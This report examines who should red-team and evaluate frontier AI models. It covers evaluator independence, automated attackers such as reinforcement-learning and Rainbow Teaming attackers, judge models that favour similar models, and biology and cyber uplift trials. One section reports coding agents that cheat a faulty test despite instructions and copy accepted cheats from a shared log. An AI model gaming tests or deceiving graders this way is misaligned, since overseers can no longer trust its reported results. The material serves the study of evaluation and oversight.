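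Outsiders have more clearly changed a company's methods. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final training procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This new advice about how to look for danger could help reveal a new failure mode, though it is not the same as finding one.

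An outsider can also read the same evidence differently. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low. But it disagreed about an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed. A company under commercial pressure might misjudge whether its models have crossed such a threshold.

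### Whether companies act on the findings

A finding is of limited use if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
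| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

A mitigation, such as a new safeguard, counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86% can therefore include findings that companies did not ignore, because a company may have repaired a flaw quietly, or may already have known about it and started work. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

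The Belfer analysis doesn't show how many findings were new to the companies, and a record of responses alone isn't enough to determine that. A company could find out with little effort by giving someone both sides trust a list of the failures it already knows about before the outsiders report. Suppose the list has 20 failure modes and the outsiders find 12, of which nine are on the list and three are new. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 12 / 9, or about 27. The two groups have found 23 between them, so roughly four remain unfound, and probably more if they share blind spots.

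### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the code agree that the teams evaluating the most capable models will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question and will have adequate resources. They also agree to use qualified independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when a company has searched and found nobody suitable.

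Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow it even if one lets outsiders read the model's reasoning and the other gives them little more access than a customer would get.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit isn't necessarily a red-teaming exercise, because an auditor might establish that a company followed its own safety procedures without anyone trying to make a model fail. But audits would address the problem, described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

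None of these rules covers who should pay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there was still no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

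### Evaluators whom the company pays or selects

Critics doubt that outsiders can be independent if the company chooses them, pays them and decides whether to invite them back. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of 12 research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry, through the charities that fund them and the staff who move between evaluators and companies.

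His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

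Bak-Coleman gives several examples. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A person credited on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist omitted this. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before OpenAI chose Goodfire to assess its models. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI's models.

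Companies and evaluators have offered some replies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Anthropic's rule against equity removes another direct reward for a favourable verdict. Anthropic also argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so somebody has to examine that material in private. METR and Apollo can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

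These replies address payment for a particular result and secret censorship fairly well, but not the hope of future work, which Bak-Coleman also raises. An evaluator who will need the company's permission to examine the next model has a reason to judge this one favorably, even if the fee is fixed and nobody owns shares.

Still, his examples show that ties existed, not that they biased the results. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold in the same assessment during which one evaluator was discussing a job at the company. The ties may have had some influence, but they didn't prevent METR from publicly contradicting Anthropic on an important point.

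An outside tester's independence matters more when they report finding nothing than when they report a flaw. If a paid tester finds a way past a safeguard, the company can check by repeating the attack, so the tester's motives hardly matter. If the tester finds nothing, readers need to know how hard the tester looked and whether anything discouraged a longer search. A company that only wants to find more failure modes can therefore reasonably hire former employees and other people with close ties to it, provided their methods differ from those of its staff. For a public claim that a model is safe, it would be better for a regulator or another body to choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

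Some outsiders could also test models without an invitation, but companies' terms of service have made this risky. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* describes terms that prohibit independent safety research and expose researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish such research. A safe harbour would open testing to people no company had thought to select, though they would usually have only an ordinary customer's access.

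## AI systems as members of the team

Good outside evaluators are scarce, and each one needs time and access. By contrast, a company can run many copies of an AI attacker at once, without exposing anyone to distressing material. Automated attacks already dominate the red-teaming research that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. But copies of one model may repeat each other's attacks much more than the same number of people would, so a large AI team may have searched less widely than its size suggests.

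### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes the loop that most automated attackers use. A language model writes an attack and sends it to the target. A second model scores the target's reply. The first model then uses the score to revise the attack and tries again.

An early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), shows how such an attacker can become repetitive. The DeepMind researchers used the language model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A classifier, a program trained to sort text, flagged offensive replies. Before any special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. One trained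 version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and a typical one asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

An attacker that learns only from its success rate has good reason to repeat itself. Suppose three kinds of attack, each exposing a different failure mode, succeed on 40%, 20% and 10% of attempts. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of attempts that go to each kind, the overall success rate is

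0.4w₁ + 0.2w₂ + 0.1w₃

The number of successes is highest when every attempt goes to the first kind. In 100 attempts, that would give about 40 successes but find only one failure mode. Dividing the attempts equally would give only about 23 successes, but at least a 97% chance of finding each of the three failure modes.

### Methods that reward variety

Perez and colleagues limited the problem by penalising the attacker for drifting too far from the original model's writing. When the weight on this penalty, α, was 0.3, the attacker's questions settled on the topic of invisibility. At α = 0.4, its questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset.

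Later methods build variety into the search. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two, Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus, which rewrite existing prompts to fit different combinations of risk category and attack style, such as discrimination and deliberate misspelling. In Rainbow Teaming, a new prompt competes only with others in the same combination, so a successful attack in one can't displace a weaker attack in another. But people choose the categories in advance, so the search may miss failures that don't fit any of them. Attacks from two categories may also exploit the same weakness.

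Variety in the target's replies also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt safely several times and then unsafely. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method that looks for different replies to each prompt. The method found more unsafe replies than ordinary random sampling in nearly all the combinations tested.

### People and machines on the same targets

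The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a platform where people try to make AI systems reveal hidden text or break other rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. "Automation" here means running a program, which might use AI or simply try many variations.

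Much of this advantage could come from the number of tries. Only about 2% of all attempts succeeded, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight in manual ones. Users also chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled and may also have faced harder challenges.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise attacks and that programs then carry them out systematically. This is sensible, but their data support it only to a limited extent. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%, though some may have combined the two only because they were stuck.

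*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found security flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The best agent was a version of ARTEMIS, a system in which one AI supervisor directs several other AIs. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals on a measure combining difficulty and severity. An agent that used GPT-5 with simpler software outscored only two. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

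*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that the best of 12 AI configurations scored 4,900 points on the same problems as the human teams in a 2026 security competition. That score would have placed it second among the top ten teams, and its model use cost $96.32.

Success rates per attempt are a poor way to compare people with machines. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests mix experts with beginners, some of whom submit the same attack repeatedly, and that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one. Organisers would do better to compare what people and machines find on the same budget or in the same time.

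### Whether they find different failures

Machines can get higher scores or solve rates than people without finding any failures that people miss. Mulla and colleagues compared solve rates, not failure modes. On one Crucible challenge, all nine users who succeeded had used automation. On another, all seven who succeeded had worked by hand, but only about two users had tried automation.

The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study differed greatly in what they found. Their 69 valid findings covered 49 separate vulnerabilities. Most people found the same two, but only one or two people found most of the others. No one found more than 13. The agents were good at systematically listing and checking many machines, but struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. ARTEMIS came second and had nine valid findings. For an organiser building a team, its rank matters less than how many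 of those findings the people had missed, which can't be worked out from the rank.

The security competition provides better evidence that people and agents differ, since some problems were hard for people but not for agents, and vice versa. Agents had particular trouble with problems that required a lot of interaction with the system under attack. If the same is true of attacks on AI models, people and agents should make a good mixed team.

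Perez and colleagues found signs that human and AI attackers question a language model differently. About 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the AI attackers. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies in the automated test, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. However, a new phrase does not necessarily mean a new failure mode, and half a million machine-written questions would be expected to contain some phrases that a smaller human dataset lacked.

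Instructions could also explain some differences between human and AI attackers. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people often draw on their domain expertise, while those for AI attackers mostly don't. Giving both the same brief and sorting their findings into the same categories would make the comparison fairer.

### One model or several

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had each of four models attack the same practice target 100 times. The target had three weak services: a web shop with a vulnerable database, a login with an easily guessed password, and a file server open to anyone. Erdem counted how often each model broke into all three services in a single run and how many different sequences of attack stages it used.

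| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Different sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4, broke into all three services in 61 runs, but outages cut 39 of its runs short. It also ran at a different randomness setting, so its variety can't be compared with that of the other models.

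The most reliable model was therefore not the most varied. Every model faced the same three services, so GPT-4o-mini's 98 sequences did not reveal 98 weaknesses. Its more useful difference was how often it went further after getting in. It downloaded confidential files in 70 runs and read the passwords in them in 52, while Gemini downloaded the files in 32 runs and read the passwords in two.

The table below gives the expected number of goals that at least one of two separate runs would reach, estimated from Erdem's results. The last column counts the three break-ins plus downloading the files and reading the passwords.

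| Two runs | Three break-ins | All five goals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini twice | 2.96 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini twice | 2.87 | 4.55 |
| One of each | 2.96 | 4.28 |

If only the break-ins count, adding a second Gemini run is as good as adding a GPT-4o-mini run. If all five goals count, two GPT-4o-mini runs beat one run of each model, so using two models is not always better than using one. An organiser who chose the most reliable model would do badly if the later goals mattered. These are small, older models, and GPT-4o-mini took more steps per run, so the method of comparison is more useful than the ranking.

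A larger study makes a stronger case for using several models, though it concerns flaws in ordinary software. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on the same code. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The most successful combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (about 60%) over its two runs. Thirty-eight of the flaws were each found by only one model.

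This comparison favours the pool, which had 48 runs against GLM-5.3's two. A fairer test would also run GLM-5.3 48 times. Still, the results show how misleading repeated runs of one model can be. GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 flaws per run, so 82 of its 160 must have appeared in both runs. The Lincoln–Petersen formula then gives a total of at most

121 × 121 / 82 ≈ 179

A team relying on this estimate would think it had found about 90% of the flaws, when there were at least 265.

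The covariance formula implies that copies of one model are prone to this problem, because the same flaws are hard for all of them to find. In the earlier example with ten failure modes, 100 copies of the type A tester would find almost all of modes 1 to 6 and none of the other four. Another copy would add almost nothing, while one type B tester would add about 1.2 modes.

A second model can be cheap. GPT-5.6 Luna found an average of 105.5 flaws per run at $0.11 each, compared with $0.87 each for GLM-5.3. A more detailed prompt may also help the first model find more flaws. GLM-5.1 found 71.5 flaws per run with a detailed prompt, compared with 30.5 with a minimal one. Organisers should try both better instructions and other models, and judge each by the new failure modes it adds.

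### Personas as a substitute for varied people

An organiser could also try to get variety from one model by telling it to write as different people. In their 2025 study, *PersonaTeaming*, Deng and colleagues added such personas to RainbowPlus. Some were experts, such as a political strategist or a "historical revisionist", and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote four personas and had a model generate others to suit each prompt. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six target models in a follow-up with the same title.

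| Persona | Success, one target (2025) | Success, six targets (2026) | Variety of wording (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist was the most successful persona in both studies, but its prompts were less varied than those written without a persona. The difference was larger in the first study, where its prompts scored 0.51 for variety, compared with 0.61 for those without a persona. Overall, generated personas produced more varied wording and had at least slightly higher success rates.

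The variety score measures how few words the prompts share, so it can rise even if the attacks exploit the same weakness. There are signs that this happened. Words such as "historical" and "prohibition" were typical of successful prompts without a persona, while "prohibition", "1920s" and "great depression" were typical of those with the stay-at-home mother persona. The persona added details such as "homemade", but many of its successful attacks apparently still relied on setting the request in the past.

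These experiments compared automated methods with one another, not with real people from the backgrounds the personas represent. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that personas are far from capturing people's expertise and experience, and can be stereotypical. A persona can change what a model writes about but can't supply local knowledge the model lacks, so an organiser who needs that knowledge should still recruit people who have it.

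Personas may be more useful for giving human testers ideas. In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas, and a model used them to rewrite attacks. All 11 practitioners were surprised by some of the results and said they would not have thought of those directions themselves. But they used personas only after two practice sessions with other methods, so the study can't show how much personas improved their work.

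### Shared mistakes and biased judges

Using models from several companies helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

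Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, probably to people too. The study also doesn't measure whether models miss the same failure modes, which is what a red team's coverage depends on, but whether they give the same wrong answer.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) is closer to the second question, though it tests whether models can write secure code rather than find flaws. The best of six models produced working, secure code for 113 of 450 tasks, or 25%. At least one model succeeded on 198 tasks, so using several models helped considerably. But all six failed on the other 252, or 56%. If each had succeeded independently 25% of the time, all six would have failed on only about 18%. The other five were slightly weaker than the best, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The more likely reason is that some tasks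 were hard for all six.

Shared mistakes can also hide failures when one model grades another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the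 models became more capable.

If a judge model makes the same mistake as the target, it may pass a dangerous answer as correct. It is therefore risky to use the same model as attacker, target and judge, as Deng and colleagues did with GPT-4o in 2025. A judge from another company should help, but probably won't remove the problem. People should also grade a random sample, including answers the judge passed. They should read original transcripts as well as summaries, since a person in one alignment audit caught something missing from the automated auditor's summary.

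### AI testers that copy one another

AI agents can also become more alike during an exercise if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code, but one of the tests for it was faulty, and only code written to cheat that test could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the faulty test instead.

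In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record.

The effect also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

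Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in some conditions. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An organiser should therefore not assume that one company's models are always safer.

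Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. The agents weren't attacking other models, but an AI red team with a shared log of accepted findings could have a similar problem. If one agent discovers that the grader scores garbled answers as harmful, others may copy the trick and fill the log with false findings.

An organiser can reduce this risk by running AI testers separately at first and starting each task with a fresh agent. If the agents later share a log, a person should check each finding before it is added. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for one model and from 17% to 58% for another.

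## Who belongs on a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation often has to support a claim that a danger is absent, for example that a model would give a novice no real help with a biological attack. If testers see no such help, the model may be unable to give it, or the testers may have asked badly, studied too few people or failed to recognise good advice. Ruling out such mistakes takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them.

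Inconclusive tests can also affect how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### How a missing skill distorts the result

A domain expert knows what would make an attack succeed and where attackers usually get stuck. Without one, a team may test whether the model can supply facts that anyone could look up, and skip the step where most people fail.

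The same expert may be a poor user of AI, like the physician in the earlier example of a subtle medical error. A virologist who gives up after one vague answer makes the model look safer than it is. An elicitation engineer who gets a confidently worded ten-page procedure from the model, but can't tell whether it would work, could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose novices working alone answer 20% of a set of questions correctly, and the model alone answers 80%. If novices adopt the model's answer on a share u of the questions, chosen without regard to who is right, and otherwise use their own, they will score

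20 + 60u per cent

Suppose participants score 20% on a test by themselves and the model scores 80%. If they adopt the model's answer half the time, they score 50%, and the evaluators report a gain of 30 points. That gain could double to 60 points, with no change in the model, if people learned to always use its answer. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model could enable therefore need someone who can bring out its full ability, even if typical users can't.

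A fair trial also needs a comparison group, because much of the biology information a model provides is already on the internet. Someone has to make sure that the two groups differ only in their access to the model and are large enough to reveal a worrying difference in results.

### RAND's teams of planners

An early exercise by the American research institute RAND shows how much depends on who takes part. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes small teams that played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. The 12 main teams, called red cells, had three members each. RAND suggested including a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. In each of four fictional scenarios, one red cell had only the internet, and two others also had a language model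 from 2023, either model A or model B. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

RAND added three cells with different skills to the third scenario. Members of the two "crimson" cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Members of the "black" cell were highly experienced with language models, including jailbreaking, but had no background in biology or operations.

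Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, each judging only their own field. The overall viability score was the geometric mean of the two results:

√(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

| Cell in the third scenario | Language model | Viability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | None | 3.57 |
| Red | A | 2.37 |
| Red | B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | B | 1.25 |
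| Black | B | 5.24 |

Across all four scenarios, red cells with a language model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the scale's satisfactory range. But the three cells that used model B in the third scenario differed by up to four points. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition seemed to affect the results more than access to a language model did.

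This is an unusually direct comparison of teams with different skills, but one black cell and two crimson cells are too few to support strong conclusions. RAND added the black cell after the red cells had trouble getting help from the models, so it started and finished later. Only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by an average of more than half a point. Subtracting half a point from its score would leave 4.74, which is still the highest in its scenario but below the 5.11 that the best red cell received in an easier one.

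The black cell's success also had little to do with jailbreaking, the skill RAND had chosen it for. Chat logs and interviews showed that its members did well on biology mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully. Although the black cell did best, its result is therefore not a good reason to hire jailbreakers.

The scores are a better reason to mix the graders. In the third scenario, the red cell with model A scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, while the internet-only cell scored 3.00 and 4.25. Security experts alone would have put the model A cell 1.5 points ahead and biologists alone would have put it 3 points behind, so the two groups would have drawn opposite conclusions about whether the model had helped.

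### OpenAI's experts and students

RAND could compare only a few teams. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, in which 100 people were tested individually. Half had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and half were at student level, with at least one university course in biology. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks.

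Access to GPT-4 was associated with an increase in accuracy of 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI gave the experts, but not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The experts' larger gain could come from that version, from their skill at asking questions and noticing the model's mistakes, or from chance. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

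The trial's division of work is now more useful to an organiser than its results. Biosecurity specialists at an outside company, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks and scoring guides. One of its experts, who had a doctorate in virology, scored the answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4, and a second outside expert confirmed the scores. OpenAI trained participants to get the most out of a model and provided facilitators to answer questions.

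Even this arrangement left a problem that someone who knows how language models write could help catch. Participants with GPT-4 gave longer, more detailed answers and scored higher for completeness. OpenAI pointed out that models tend to produce a lot of detail, while people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find. Part of the gain could therefore have come from participants writing more down, even if they had learned no more.

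### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Active Site, tested how novices performed in the laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

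| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.059). But participants with models got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

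The main result is weak evidence that the models were harmless, because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Forecasters and subject-matter experts in a companion survey predicted 27% and 12%. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

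A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6% to 12.4%. To detect that increase, the trial would have needed about 310 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

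A statistician could do this calculation but could not supply the success rates it needs. Those came from experts and pilot tests, which greatly overestimated novices' success on the full set of core tasks and underestimated it on cell culture. After years of practice, experts may have forgotten what beginners find difficult. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, which would let the statistician rely less on the experts' guesses.

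Elicitation was another weakness. All participants had four hours of general training in using language models before the trial, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models most were no more successful at cell culture than the rest, which suggests that more access without more skill would not have helped much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

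The trial had much stronger safeguards against bias. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Two coordinators knew the group assignments and collected the samples, but took no part in the assessment or analysis. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and decided whether the results were safe to publish.

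### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Its 57 participants, all novices in biology, attempted eight sets of questions and programming tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models outscored experts without them on three.

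The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with and without models. The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can be good at answering written questions and much less useful to someone who has to judge whether cells in a dish look healthy. A team of only benchmark writers could easily miss this gap, which is a good reason to include someone who has taught beginners in a laboratory.

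Zhang and colleagues also ran models without a human user, and the models often did better than the novices they were supposed to help. An organiser can use the same comparison as a cheap check on elicitation. If a model scores higher alone than with a person, the person is holding it back, and the trial measures people's skill with AI as much as the model's ability.

### Choosing test subjects

The novices in these trials were test subjects. Organisers recruit test subjects because they resemble the people who might cause harm, whereas they recruit red-teamers for their skill at finding failures. Replacing the 153 novices with virologists would probably have produced many more successes, but the trials would then have measured the threat from experts rather than novices.

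The rules for building a varied red team don't apply to choosing test subjects. A red team can report everything its one brilliant member finds, but a trial's result is an average, which one brilliant novice barely changes. Organisers worried about both untrained individuals and trained biologists would do better to recruit enough of each to analyse separately, as OpenAI tried to do, than to mix them in one sample.

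The description of the attacker has to include skill with AI as well as biology. Some of Zhang and colleagues' biology novices had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models, which may have helped them. A determined attacker might practise for months or pay someone skilled with the models. A novice with four hours of training is a reasonable stand-in for a curious student but probably not for that attacker.

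RAND's exercise partly combined the two purposes. Its cells stood in for attackers, but RAND chose most of them for a mix of relevant expertise. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may still have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers accurately. The low scores could therefore be due to the people, the models or the difficulty of the task.

A trial with three groups could separate some of these causes. One group would have only the internet, a second would also have the model, and a third would have the model and an elicitation specialist who coaches them but gives no advice on biology. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much the model helps an ordinary novice, and comparing the second and third would show how much more help novices could have gotten from it with coaching. None of the four studies included a coached group. This design would be expensive,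 but a small version could show whether a larger trial is likely to understate the danger.

### Who builds a cyber test

In cybersecurity, an AI agent can attempt a whole attack by itself, so many evaluations need no test subjects but depend heavily on the people who build the target. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts build these ranges, but the ranges have lacked some features of well-defended real networks, such as people actively trying to stop the intruder.

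Building a cyber range takes different knowledge from building the agent that attacks it. A network specialist may not know why an agent loses track of a long task, and a machine-learning engineer may not notice that the network is unrealistically easy to break into. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a similar division in *AI Integrity* for government-led exercises, with intelligence-agency teams testing the security of AI infrastructure and machine-learning security companies trying to corrupt the models.

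The AI Security Institute consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its newest cyber ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could achieve.

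The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network was based on a threat model and went through a security design review. The institute credits its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team as a whole, so the credit does not show whether different people built the network, ran the models and checked the results.

Outside evaluators can build different tests and so reveal different limits. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol three sets of challenges, as it reports in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. One set asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

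| Difficulty, as labelled by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

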